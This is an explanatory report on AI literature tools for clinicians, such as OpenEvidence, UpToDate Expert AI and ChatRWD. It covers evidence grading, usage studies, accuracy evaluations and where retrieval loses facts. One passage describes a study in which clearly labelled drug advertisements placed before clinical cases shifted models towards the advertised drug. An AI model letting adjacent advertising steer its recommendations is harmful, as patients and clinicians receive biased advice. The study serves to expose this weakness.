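# Retrieval-augmented clinical literature tools: where they help with answered questions and where they break down

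## What clinical literature tools are and who uses them

Clinical literature tools answer medical questions from published research. A doctor, nurse or pharmacist types a question in ordinary language, and the software searches a collection of studies and guidelines. A language model (a program that generates text, such as the one behind ChatGPT) then writes an answer with links to the documents it used. The makers design these products for the "point of care", when a clinician is deciding what to do for a patient.

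Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) tested the best-known American tool in *OpenEvidence*, a review for health librarians. They asked OpenEvidence for "cervical screening guidelines for female patients between the age of 18-30", using a mode that writes long reports. The tool returns a summary of the research and a linked reference list. On 15 April 2026 the list had 13 references, 12 of them American. Four weeks later the same question on the same account returned 23, ten of them new. The reviewers also opened the matching article in UpToDate, a subscription reference work that human experts write and revise. It had 74 references going back to 1984 and listed its authors and their disclosures, which the OpenEvidence reports did not. OpenEvidence generates new text for each request, so two colleagues who ask the same question may read different answers. Martyniuk and McNeil also found that it tends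 to answer as if the user were American, which matters here because countries start cervical screening at different ages.

Some questions are much more specific. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes UpToDate, shows a sample query to the AI version of UpToDate on its page *Generative AI for medical professionals*. The query, written in clinical shorthand, is about what could explain brain lesions and lung masses in a 49-year-old with vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels) who has taken high-dose steroids for a long time. The answer starts by restating the question in full, so the clinician can catch a misreading before going further.

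Most of these products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search retrieves text and supplies it to a language model, which then writes the answer. Without retrieval, a language model generates references from patterns in its training text, so it can produce a plausible author, journal and year for an article that doesn't exist. Its training text also stops at some date, so it lacks any trial published later. Retrieval eases both problems because the references come from a collection of real documents, and the operator can add new ones without retraining the model. Errors remain possible, since the search can miss the study that matters and the model can misreport a real paper. Philip and Kurian (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, another librarians' review, therefore go too far in saying that RAG "overcomes" the model's tendency to make things up, and they compared the tool with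 ChatGPT on only a few questions.

### The evidence behind an answer

Clinicians break a treatment question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). In the question "In adults with atrial fibrillation, does apixaban prevent more strokes than warfarin?", the population is adults with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The intervention is apixaban, a newer blood thinner, the comparison is warfarin, an older one, and the outcome is stroke. If the patient is on dialysis, the population changes, and the studies that answered the first question may have excluded dialysis patients.

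In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign patients to apixaban or warfarin. With enough patients, the two groups should be alike in everything except the drug, so a difference in strokes probably comes from the drug. In an observational study, researchers record what happened to patients whose doctors chose the drug. Those doctors may have steered people with failing kidneys towards warfarin, in which case the warfarin group was sicker from the start. Statistical adjustment can correct for differences that somebody measured, but it can't reliably correct for the rest.

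In a systematic review, researchers use a stated search method to try to find every study on a question, then appraise each one. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which combines the studies' results into a single weighted average. In the simplest version, each study's weight is 1 / (standard error)², where the standard error measures how uncertain that study's result is. A trial with half the standard error of another therefore counts four times as much. A guideline recommends what to do. Its panel weighs the evidence together with harms, costs and what patients tend to prefer, so two panels can read the same trials and give different advice.

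Guideline panels and reviewers need some way to say how far they trust an estimate. Many of them, the World Health Organization included, use a system called GRADE. It has four levels of certainty:

- **High:** the true effect very probably lies close to the estimate.
- **Moderate:** it is probably close, but could be substantially different.
- **Low:** it may well be substantially different.
- **Very low:** it probably is substantially different.

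Evidence from randomised trials traditionally starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Raters then look for five reasons to lower it:

- **Risk of bias** means flaws in the design or conduct of the studies, for instance when the people judging whether a patient had a stroke knew which drug the patient was taking.
- **Inconsistency** means that the studies disagree with each other by more than chance would explain.
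- **Indirectness** is the gap between the patients, treatments or outcomes in the studies and those in the question. A trial in 60-year-olds is indirect evidence about a woman of 90.
- **Imprecision** means too few patients or events, so that the plausible range runs from a worthwhile benefit to none at all.
- **Publication bias** arises when studies with disappointing results stay in a drawer and the published ones flatter the treatment.

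Each of these usually lowers the rating by one level, or two when the problem is very serious. Evidence from a few small trials in the wrong age group can therefore fall from high to low even if the researchers ran the trials well. Raters can also raise the rating of observational evidence, most often because the effect is very large. Each rating applies to a single outcome, so the same set of trials may give high certainty about strokes and low certainty about a rare kind of bleeding. The 23 links under the cervical screening report could lead to evidence of any grade, because neither a reference list nor its length shows how certain the evidence is.

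### The tools and who pays for them

OpenEvidence says it searches tens of millions of documents. By April 2026, according to Martyniuk and McNeil, it had licensing deals with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network of journals, the publisher Wiley, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (which writes American cancer guidelines) and Cochrane (which publishes systematic reviews). They could not establish whether all of these deals let the company train its model on full articles, as the one with the *New England Journal* does. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company now offers a default model that replies in under five seconds, another that searches more and takes about 30 seconds, and a third that spends five minutes on a full report. The company recommends the slowest for complex cases and questions where the evidence is unsettled.

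OpenEvidence is free for verified clinicians. Drug and medical-device companies fund the core product through advertising, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice*, which summarizes an NBC News story. OpenEvidence (2024) denies in its advertising policy that advertisers can influence answers, and describes the answering software and the ad software as "fully unconnected systems". The policy also permits contextual advertising, which normally means ads that match what the user is looking at, and the company reserves the right to change the policy at any time.

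An experiment at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York suggests why that separation is important. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes how researchers gave 12 general-purpose models 33 physician-written cases, either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and in 47.6% with it. In four cases, the advertised drug went from never being chosen to always being chosen. Most of the shift seems to have been between drugs that were all reasonable for the patient, so a reviewer who checks only whether an answer is acceptable would miss it. The ads did not clearly push the models towards plainly inferior drugs. The team did not test OpenEvidence's own advertising. If the company keeps ads out of the text its model reads, they cannot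 influence the model in this way, although clinicians still see them.

UpToDate Expert AI uses a much narrower set of sources. Wolters Kluwer's *UpToDate Expert AI* states that the product draws only on UpToDate's own articles, so the model summarises the work of experts who have already read the studies. A new trial therefore cannot inform an answer until an editor has added it to an article. At the launch, Wolters Kluwer (2025) promised one-click access to each answer's assumptions, source in UpToDate and reasoning steps. Hospitals and individuals pay by subscription. Wolters Kluwer's *The advanced clinical solution with simplified CME* lists a starting price of $579 a year for professionals, and the AI comes with the higher "Pro Plus" package, trainee subscriptions and some hospital contracts.

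DynaMed, ClinicalKey and BMJ Best Practice have also each put an AI interface on top of material their editors already maintained, according to Vera Health's *UpToDate vs DynaMed vs BMJ Best Practice vs ClinicalKey AI* (2026), a comparison by a company that competes with them. Their AI versions drew little public attention at first. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared US internet searches for OpenEvidence, DynaMed AI and ClinicalKey AI up to June 2025, and OpenEvidence accounted for 98.7% of them. Searches are a crude measure, though, since a doctor whose hospital subscribes to DynaMed doesn't need to look for it on Google.

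General models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the open web before they answer. This gives them access to guidelines, journal abstracts, free articles, news stories and commercial pages, but not to much of the material behind publishers' paywalls. Users can pay for a subscription or use a free version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a specialised version with clinical search and citations, so far free to verified clinicians in the United States. Quartz (2026) reports that the tool's search covers millions of peer-reviewed publications. It has a similar function to OpenEvidence but uses a general model.

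When no published study fits a case, a different kind of system runs a new analysis on the records of past patients. Truveta, which sells access to such records, argues in *650,000 American physicians. One AI tool* (2026) that literature tools leave a gap in these cases.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Most of what is known about how clinicians use these tools comes from one study. On 15 October 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an analysis by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues of every question that verified US clinicians had put to OpenEvidence since January 2024. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports about 950,000 clinicians, 270 million queries, and a rise in monthly active users from 355 at the start to 703,265 in June 2026. Queries per active user rose from 18 a month to nearly 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im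 Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian medical news report. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5 and physicians 37.1.

Treatment is the main subject of queries. The researchers used a language model to sort queries by purpose, and found that 51.9% concerned clinical decisions and 13.9% diagnosis. Gesund.at, which puts the classified sample at 38.8 million queries, reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions were about treatment and management and 14.1% about drug information. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same order in 620 OpenEvidence questions, with therapeutics and toxicity the largest theme, ahead of diagnosis. This is only mild confirmation, because OpenEvidence also supplied the questions for that study and Jena is an author of both.

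Between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's own field, depending on the specialty, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026). The share was highest in emergency medicine, though part of that figure may be an artefact of how the questions were sorted. Emergency doctors treat every organ system, so a question about heart rhythm may count as cardiology even though it is an ordinary part of their work. Even 35% is a large share. Jeannot, writing for Swiss doctors in *OpenEvidence* (2026), worries about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when it is wrong, since answers outside their own field are the ones clinicians are least able to check from memory. These are also the answers they most need help with, and a count of questions doesn't show which effect is larger.

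Younger doctors use the tool most. Nonalgorithmic reports a use ratio of 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation, meaning that their share of use was about two and a half times their share of the workforce. The ratio for doctors still in specialist training was 1.84. Internists, family doctors and cancer specialists were heavy users, while eye surgeons, orthopaedic surgeons and radiologists used it much less.

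Three OpenEvidence employees co-wrote the study, and the JAMA Network licenses its content to the company, as Jeannot points out. The study counted queries and did not measure whether the answers were right or whether patients did better, so these ties are less troubling than they would be in a study of accuracy. The study also found fewer users than the company reported. OpenEvidence told NBC News in spring 2026 that about 650,000 American physicians were using the service, whereas the study found 556,200 physicians over the whole two and a half years. The company may have used a looser definition of a user.

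Evidence from outside the company is limited but consistent with this. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a survey of 54 doctors who care for inpatients at one American institution, 36 used AI at work. Of those, 28 used OpenEvidence and 4 used ChatGPT. They did so on their own initiative, and the institution had neither endorsed nor blocked any of the tools. Hospitals have since begun to adopt the tools themselves. Mount Sinai connected OpenEvidence to its electronic records in March 2026, and Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that any American hospital has been able to do the same for free since 3 December. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026, however, and doctors in Germany and Austria can no longer use it.

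## Deciding whether published studies already answer the question

A tool that searches the literature can only report what has been published, so before relying on one, a clinician needs a rough idea of whether anyone has studied the question. PICO gives a quick way to check. The clinician writes down the question's population, intervention, comparison and outcome, then looks for a systematic review or guideline that matches all four or, failing that, a single study. The closest match shows whether the question is answered, partly answered or novel. Some questions fall outside this scheme because no published study could settle them.

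A doctor might ask whether rubbing sugar gel inside the cheeks of at-risk newborns prevents low blood sugar soon after birth. A Cochrane review matches this question's population (newborns at risk), intervention (dextrose gel), comparison (placebo gel) and outcome (low blood sugar). It combined two trials with 2,548 babies and found a relative risk of 0.87, meaning that low blood sugar was 13% less common with the sugar gel than with the placebo. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.79 to 0.95. Varrio, De Luca and Kuitunen (2025), in *Evidence certainty in neonatology*, list this among the few high-certainty results in newborn medicine, so the question is answered. They also list a result on whether a lumbar puncture (drawing fluid from the lower spine with a needle) goes faster with the baby lying on its side or sitting up. Two trials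 with 1,102 babies found no clear difference, which also answers the question.

A question is partly answered when a published study closely matches it but differs on one part. For example, someone might ask whether women under 35 with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, are hospitalized less often on the drug adalimumab than on infliximab. Researchers have compared these two drugs in adults with ulcerative colitis, but young women were only some of the patients and may not respond like the average. It helps to write down which part doesn't match, because that is the part of the answer to distrust.

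Colchicine, a gout drug, and misoprostol, which protects the stomach lining, can both loosen the bowels. A doctor might therefore consider either one for stubborn constipation and wonder which leads to fewer emergency visits. This question is novel because a search can find papers about each drug, but apparently none that compares them on this outcome. Low, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested five AI systems on 50 questions, including this one and the colitis question, in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*.

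When a man phones about chest pain and asks whether to come in tonight, the decision depends mostly on facts about him, such as his pulse and his heart tracing, even though there is plenty of research on chest pain. Other questions depend on what a patient wants or on which treatments the local hospital can provide. A literature tool may give useful background for all of these questions, but journals don't contain the missing facts.

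A small change in wording can change whether published studies address a question. Low and colleagues found published work on whether newer "biologic" drugs for rheumatoid arthritis affect how much opioid medication patients take, but none on whether the same drugs affect how much prednisone, a steroid, these patients take.

### Fifty questions and five systems

Low and colleagues wanted to know how much a tool's usefulness depends on whether a literature exists. Their questions came from physicians who had asked for evidence to guide a decision, or took such requests as a model. Three members of the team searched the literature for keywords from each question. They labelled a question novel if they found no obvious match for its combination of disease, treatment, comparison and outcome, and settled the label by a consensus vote. This gave 23 novel questions and 27 with a literature. (Two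 of the 27 are identical, so there were really 49 questions.)

The team put the questions to OpenEvidence, to three general models answering without a literature search (ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to Atropos Health's ChatRWD. ChatRWD runs a new study on the records of past patients instead of looking for published studies.

Nine physicians then graded every answer on whether it addressed the question, had reasonable evidence behind it, and was good enough to justify or change what they do. An answer counted as actionable if at least five of the nine said it met the last criterion. The table gives the percentages that Low and colleagues report, with the counts those percentages imply.

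| | 27 questions with a literature | 23 novel questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence: actionable | 13 (48.2%) | 2 (8.7%) |
| OpenEvidence: relevant and evidence-based | 10 (37.0%) | 2 (8.7%) |
| ChatRWD: actionable | 10 (37.0%) | 12 (52.2%) |
| ChatRWD: relevant and evidence-based | 14 (51.9%) | 15 (65.2%) |

Nearly half of OpenEvidence's answers were actionable when the question was not novel, compared with fewer than one in ten when it was. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, a gap at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand if novelty made no difference. ChatRWD's difference between the two groups of questions is small enough to be chance. On novel questions, ChatRWD alone gave actionable answers 52.2% of the time, and adding OpenEvidence did not raise that figure.

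Every reference OpenEvidence gave led to a real and correct paper. The reviewers called none of its 43 answers irrelevant, but they agreed that only 12 fully matched the question. The other 31 were near misses. One reviewer found the tool useful for gathering sources on a topic but often unable to answer the specific question. Another disagreed and thought it sometimes reasoned well from existing studies to a novel case. A near miss is harder to spot than a made-up reference because the links work and the papers are about the right disease. To catch one, the reader has to compare the four parts of the question with the four parts of the study.

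The reviewers sometimes accepted studies that didn't quite fit the question. Low and colleagues describe "actionable" as the stricter standard, yet OpenEvidence met it more often than the "relevant and evidence-based" one (30% of all questions, compared with 24%). The most likely explanation is that physicians are used to acting on such studies.

The three general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2% and 10% of the questions. The researchers could not find 25.5% of ChatGPT's references, 46% of Claude's or 47.2% of Gemini's. These models date from early 2024 and had no search step in this study, so the results don't indicate how well the general models that clinicians use now perform. Later studies have compared those newer models directly with OpenEvidence.

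### How ChatRWD runs a study, and how it goes wrong

One of the 50 questions asks whether migraine-specific drugs reduce emergency visits over a year more than ordinary painkillers do. ChatRWD handles a question like this in four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the question in PICO form and identifies the type of study it needs.
2. The software searches a library of ready-made definitions for each part. A definition turns a phrase such as "metastatic solid tumour" into a list of the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter in their records.
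3. The software writes a database query that picks out the matching patients, and a separate statistics program compares the groups.
4. The language model summarises the result.

The statistics program does the calculation, so the model has fewer chances to invent numbers. The user can also correct the PICO form and the definitions before the study runs. The records came from 63 million American patients according to the preprint, but 159 million according to the later journal version.

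Reviewers noted a wrongly specified study in 21 of ChatRWD's 47 answers, and in nine of them the error was major. In the migraine question, the definition of "migraine medications" included antibiotics. For a question about leg surgery, the system included patients who had had arm surgery, and in some questions about drug combinations it confused "and" with "or". One reviewer added that it often missed time limits such as "in the last year". Someone who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice these errors, because a comparison of the wrong patients still produces a neat result with a large sample.

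According to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH24*, each ChatRWD answer includes a score for how well the dataset suits the question, and the average in this evaluation was 79.8. The score applies to the dataset, so a high score may do little to rule out a badly defined patient group within it.

Even a correctly specified study of this kind is observational, and ChatRWD can match patients only on what their records contain. One reviewer doubted they would choose a chemotherapy or biologic drug based on a ChatRWD study alone, and had seen some ChatRWD studies that contradicted apparently good published research. The same reviewer had interpreted the question about actionability more loosely for ChatRWD, as whether to "consider" changing practice, so at least one of the nine votes reflected a different standard for each product.

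### How far to trust the comparison

Atropos Health funded the study and employed both lead authors, and it now advertises the scores, 58% for ChatRWD against 24% for OpenEvidence, on its *ChatRWD* product page. The three people who decided which questions were novel also worked for the company. None of the nine reviewers worked for either company, but they knew which product they were grading because each system's answers have a recognisable layout.

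The choice of questions favoured ChatRWD. Each question had to compare two active treatments, suit a cohort study (one that follows groups of patients over time) and use definitions already in ChatRWD's library. The team excluded questions about dose, duration and how to give a drug, which clinicians often ask.

The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Low and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For actionability, kappa was 0.38 across all five systems and 0.24 for OpenEvidence and ChatRWD separately. Because the threshold was five votes out of nine, a different panel could easily have moved several answers across that threshold.

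These problems make the ranking of the two products unreliable, and OpenEvidence's 13-to-10 lead on questions that published studies address would be weak evidence even without these problems. The drop in OpenEvidence's own results on questions without such studies is much more reliable, because a reviewer who disliked OpenEvidence, or an employee who wanted it to lose, would have lowered its scores on both kinds of question. A better language model would not remove the cause of the drop, which is that the search has no matching study to retrieve.

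A keyword search can miss relevant papers, so some of the 23 "novel" questions may have had published answers that three people missed and OpenEvidence's search may have missed too. The two-way split also grouped partly answered questions, like the one about young women with colitis, with questions nobody had studied. This makes little difference to a clinician using the tool, since in either case it probably won't produce the study that matters.

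The study can't show how common novel questions are. The preprint suggests that a share of about half is "perhaps a lower bound", but the journal version, *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model, retrieval-augmented generation* (2025), explains that the team deliberately chose extra novel questions.

*OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review by other researchers, reports a similar pattern across 11 evaluations published between 2024 and 2026. OpenEvidence did best on structured questions based on guidelines, and its accuracy varied on complex cases. It avoided made-up references but sometimes misread the papers it cited. In several evaluations it mostly confirmed what the doctor already planned to do.

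The review is only partly independent support, since Low and colleagues' study is one of the 11. Most of the others were small or confined to a narrow field, and one used only five primary-care cases. Two used 126 and 130 questions that researchers had drawn from guidelines. These questions have answers by design, so a high score doesn't show how well the tool works when no guideline exists.

### Questions that a literature search does not settle

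Triage, or deciding how urgently a patient needs care, shows what happens when the missing information is about the patient. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test of triage*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with symptoms alone and one that added objective clinical data. They then varied details such as the patient's demographic group, producing 960 prompts. Half described clear cases and half borderline ones, and clinicians had set the correct level of urgency in advance.

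OpenEvidence gave a recommendation in 449 of the 480 clear cases and was right in 71.3% of those 449. If the 31 cases without a recommendation count as failures, the figure drops to about two thirds. It rated 12.5% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. Most of its errors overstated urgency, and it sent 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home to some form of care. In an earlier run of the same test, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for the public, underrated 51.6% of the emergencies and overrated 64.8% of the home cases.

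Adding objective data to the symptoms cut the share of emergencies that OpenEvidence underrated from 25% to zero, and unnecessary referrals of home cases from 78.7% to 57.8%. The tool had the same literature available in both versions, so the improvement came from the added patient data. A nurse with a triage question will probably gain more by taking the patient's blood pressure than by rewording the search.

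OpenEvidence declined to choose a level of care in 65 of the 960 responses. All 65 were for patients who needed only home or routine care and whose prompts gave only symptoms. Declining is reasonable when the prompt leaves out information needed for the decision, but the clinician still has to choose a level of care.

### How common each class is

Low and colleagues write in their conclusion that nearly 80% of care decisions lack high-quality evidence because no specific study exists. They cite a 2010 paper from a congenital heart disease journal, and in their introduction they apply the same figure only to "some specialties". No survey seems to have sorted a large sample of clinicians' questions into the four classes, but several come close enough to give a rough picture.

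Many questions never reach the sorting stage. Librarians distinguish background questions, which ask for general knowledge ("what causes gout?"), from foreground questions, which ask about a choice for a particular kind of patient. A good reference work can answer most background questions. In *Clinical questions in primary care*, 132 of the 206 usable questions collected from 31 clinicians were background questions and 44 were about treatment. In *Translating Clinical Questions by Physicians Into Searchable Queries*, 56.5% of 695 queries were background questions and 30.6% concerned therapy. PICO therefore matters for roughly a fifth to a third of what clinicians ask. Similarly, a third of physicians' OpenEvidence queries concerned treatment and management.

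Clinicians also leave unanswered many questions that already have answers. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites three American studies in which clinicians never resolved 64%, 45% and 70% of the questions that came up. Their main reasons included lack of time and the belief that a search would not give a definite answer. A fast literature tool removes the first obstacle, but its speed doesn't help with a novel question, where clinicians are right that a search won't give a definite answer.

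Even when there are published studies on a question, the evidence is usually weak. Four surveys counted how often Cochrane reviews and similar work reach each level of certainty in the GRADE system. *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, by Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, covers a random sample of reviews from all fields. *Patient-important outcomes in systematic reviews* covers 290 recent Cochrane reviews. Varrio and colleagues looked at newborn care, and *Exploring evidence gaps in clinical trials in thermal burns care* covers burn treatment.

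| Survey | What it counted | High | Moderate | Low | Very low | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howick and colleagues | 1,567 treatments, by their best-rated outcome | 12% | 30% | 34% | 24% | left out |
| *Patient-important outcomes in systematic reviews* | 1,414 outcomes | 12% | 28% | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| Varrio and colleagues | 443 outcomes in newborn care | 2% | 20% | 44% | 34% | left out |
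| *Exploring evidence gaps in clinical trials in thermal burns care* | 207 outcomes in burns care | 3% | 7% | 20% | 49% | 22% |

The last column is the closest thing to a count of novel questions. Cochrane reviewers decide which outcomes matter before they look at the results, so a blank usually means that no trial had measured an outcome they wanted to know about. This happened for about one outcome in eight across medicine and perhaps one in five in burns care. The true share of novel questions is probably higher, because people tend to write reviews on subjects where they expect to find studies.

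Evidence rated low or very low is far more common than no evidence at all, so later research could easily change the answers to most questions that have been studied. Even a tool that retrieves the right studies can sound more confident than they justify. OpenEvidence has responded with EvidenceGrade, a feature that appraises the research behind an answer (HIT Consultant, 2026).

Burns specialists and heart specialists using the same tool are working with very different literatures. All six high-certainty results in the burns survey came from a single review of beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) in critically ill patients.

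Howick and colleagues left out comparisons between two active treatments, so their figures cover only comparisons with placebo, usual care or no treatment. Clinicians often want to know which of two drugs to give, as in all 50 of Low and colleagues' questions. Clinicians also ask about side effects, but the reviews measured harms for only 36.8% of the treatments. A question about a drug's harms is therefore more likely to be novel than one about its benefits.

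Guidelines make it harder to tell whether a question has been answered, because a panel often has to recommend something even if no one has done a study. A guideline can match all four parts of a question and rest only on the panel's judgement. *Rigour of Development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examined 76 European and American heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024 and found that 46% of the recommendations rested on expert opinion alone. Most guidelines print a letter or grade beside each recommendation, which is worth checking before calling a question answered. A literature tool that quotes the recommendation without the grade makes the panel's opinion look like a research finding.

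In *Coevolutionary analysis of evidence and recommendations in STEMI clinical practice guidelines*, Borges do Nascimento, Lopes and colleagues examined guidelines for major heart attacks, one of the most intensively studied conditions in medicine. High-quality evidence supported only 17.7% of 2,139 recommendations. Even among the strongest recommendations, about 70% relied on moderate or low-quality evidence. These proportions fluctuated between 1990 and 2023 with little lasting improvement.

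The picture is similar in general practice. *How good is the evidence to support primary care practice?* (2017) covers 3,251 recommendations in an online reference work for generalists. Of these, 18% received the top grade, meaning they were based on consistent, good-quality studies of outcomes that patients notice. Another 49% received the bottom grade, meaning they were based on expert opinion, usual practice or studies of stand-in measures such as laboratory values. Top grades were most common for treatment and least common for diagnosis.

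## How a tool turns a question into a cited answer, and what is lost at each step

A retrieval-augmented literature tool takes several steps to find and report a published answer, from building a searchable index to attaching the citations. It can lose a needed fact at any step, and the clinician sees only the final text. Companies disclose little about how their commercial tools search, so the best evidence on where facts get lost comes from academic systems, which probably have similar parts.

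### Building the index

The operator first decides which documents the tool will search. Academic systems usually start with abstracts from PubMed, the US government's catalogue of biomedical papers, because anyone can download them. A tool needs licences like OpenEvidence's to search the full text of paywalled papers. An abstract gives the main result in a few hundred words, but it often omits the dosing schedule, the results in older patients or the rarer side effects. If a clinician needs one of those omitted details, a tool that searches only abstracts can't find it.

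The software then cuts longer documents into passages, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes MedRAG, a free toolkit that later studies have reused. Of the 54.2 million passages in its index, 29.9 million come from Wikipedia, 23.9 million from PubMed, and less than 1% from 18 medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. Each PubMed passage is one abstract, averaging 296 tokens (words or pieces of words). Cutting can separate a statement from its exception. For example, a recommendation to use a drug in pregnancy may be in one passage and the warning about the first three months in the next, which the search may not return.

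The choice of collection can matter more than the quality of the search. Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedical research. It answered 74.3% correctly with no search, 88.5% with a keyword search of PubMed, and 60.4% with the same keyword search of StatPearls. Passages from the wrong kind of source therefore made its answers less accurate than having no passages.

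### Finding passages that look like the question

Keyword search scores each passage by the words it shares with the question. The usual scoring rule, BM25, gives more weight to rare words, so "ehrlichiosis" counts for more than "fever". Each repeat of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and the rule adjusts for passage length. The main weakness of keyword search is synonyms, since a question about a "heart attack" shares no useful words with a passage that uses only "myocardial infarction".

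Embedding search is meant to solve that problem. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and turns the question into a list of the same length. Engineers train the encoder so that texts on the same subject get similar lists. MedCPT, an encoder that many medical systems use, learned from the search logs of PubMed. The similarity of a question *q* and a passage *d* is the sum of the products of their numbers:

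similarity(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Suppose each list had only three numbers and the question's were (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). A passage with (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) would score 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94. A passage with (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) would score 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.12 = 0.30. The system returns the *k* highest-scoring passages, where the operator sets *k*, often to 16 or 32. The search is fast because the software can compute the passages' embeddings in advance and then encode only the question.

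Embedding search is newer than keyword search but not clearly better. When Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 passages retrieved from PubMed, its average accuracy across five question sets was 69.2% with BM25, a keyword search, and 69.4% with MedCPT, an embedding search. Merging the two result lists raised it to 70.3%. The software gives each passage 1 / (60 + rank) points for its place on each list, then adds the points. A passage ranked third on both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317, slightly more than the 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307, for a passage ranked first on one list and tenth on the other.

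Some systems add a re-ranking step, in which another model processes the question and each passage together and scores the pair. This can pick up details that are lost when the question and passage are converted into separate lists of numbers. Re-ranking is much slower because none of this work can be done before the question arrives, so the system re-ranks only a shortlist.

All of these methods look for passages that resemble the question, but such passages may not contain the fact that answers it. *SEMA-RAG* (Huang, Chen and Cheng, 2026) gives an example from a medical exam. A 62-year-old man in hospital after a stroke develops a fever, a cough and X-ray signs of pneumonia on day 7, and the question asks which bacterium is the most likely cause. MedRAG's search returned passages about pneumonia and stroke, including one on the most common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The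 model wrongly chose that bacterium, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. It needed a passage about pneumonia that starts after five or more days in hospital, for which *Staphylococcus aureus* is a common cause. The answer depends on "hospital day 7", but those few words are part of a long description and barely affect the similarity score.

Finally, the software puts the question and the chosen passages into the model's prompt, with instructions to cite sources. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, ignore a passage or attach a citation to a sentence that came from somewhere else. The order of the passages also matters. Xiong and colleagues saw that models made less use of the key passage when it was in the middle of the list than when it was near either end, which is known as the "lost-in-the-middle" effect.

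### Measuring what gets lost

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) devised a way to measure the losses at each step. For each question, they list must-have statements, the facts an adequate answer has to contain. A passage counts as relevant if it fully or partly supports at least one of these statements.

In one example, the answer must include 10 statements. The search returns 16 passages, of which 4 are relevant, and together those 4 support 4 of the statements. The model cites 5 of the passages, of which 2 are relevant.

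| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 16 | Relevant passages as a share of the 16 retrieved | 4/16 = 25% |
| Coverage at 16 | Must-have statements that at least one retrieved passage supports, as a share of all must-have statements | 4/10 = 40% |
| Miss rate at 16 | Questions with no relevant passage among the 16, as a share of all questions | Not a miss, since 4 passages are relevant |
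| Citation precision | Relevant passages as a share of the retrieved passages that the model cites | 2/5 = 40% |
| Citation recall | Cited passages as a share of the relevant passages retrieved | 2/4 = 50% |

Coverage can fall while precision stays the same. If all four relevant passages supported the same fact, precision would still be 25%, but coverage would be only 10%. In the example, the search finds nothing on six of the ten facts, so the model has to supply them from its training or leave them out. If each of the two relevant citations supports one fact, a clinician who opens every link can confirm only two of the ten.

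Citation precision doesn't measure whether a cited passage supports the sentence it is attached to. That needs a separate check, because a passage may contain a must-have fact and still not support the sentence.

All of these figures also depend on who writes the list of must-have statements. *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models' Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) used a similar list of key concepts to compare eight commercial tools, including OpenEvidence. ChatGPT compiled that list from the tools' own answers, so a fact that all eight tools missed could not appear on it.

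### Two hundred questions from search to answer

Kim and colleagues used these measures to evaluate what they call conventional RAG, a system that searches once, using the question as typed, and gives the model the highest-ranked passages. The figures here come from the 4 December 2026 version of the paper. The test used 200 questions, half from patients on an online consultation platform and half from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The index combined the MedRAG collections with 723,000 passages from clinical guidelines, and MedCPT retrieved 16 passages per question. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, answered every question with and without those passages, which gave 800 responses.

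Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 annotations. Nine medical students compared the passages and citations with the must-have statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged whether each statement in a response was true and whether the response left out anything essential. The residents and fellows did not know which model had written a response or whether it had used retrieval.

Most of the loss happened in the search. Only 21.8% of the retrieved passages were relevant, or about 3.5 of the 16 per question. The search found no relevant passages for 31% of the questions and about five each for the rest. Even counting partial support, the retrieved passages covered only 40.7% of the facts that an adequate answer needed.

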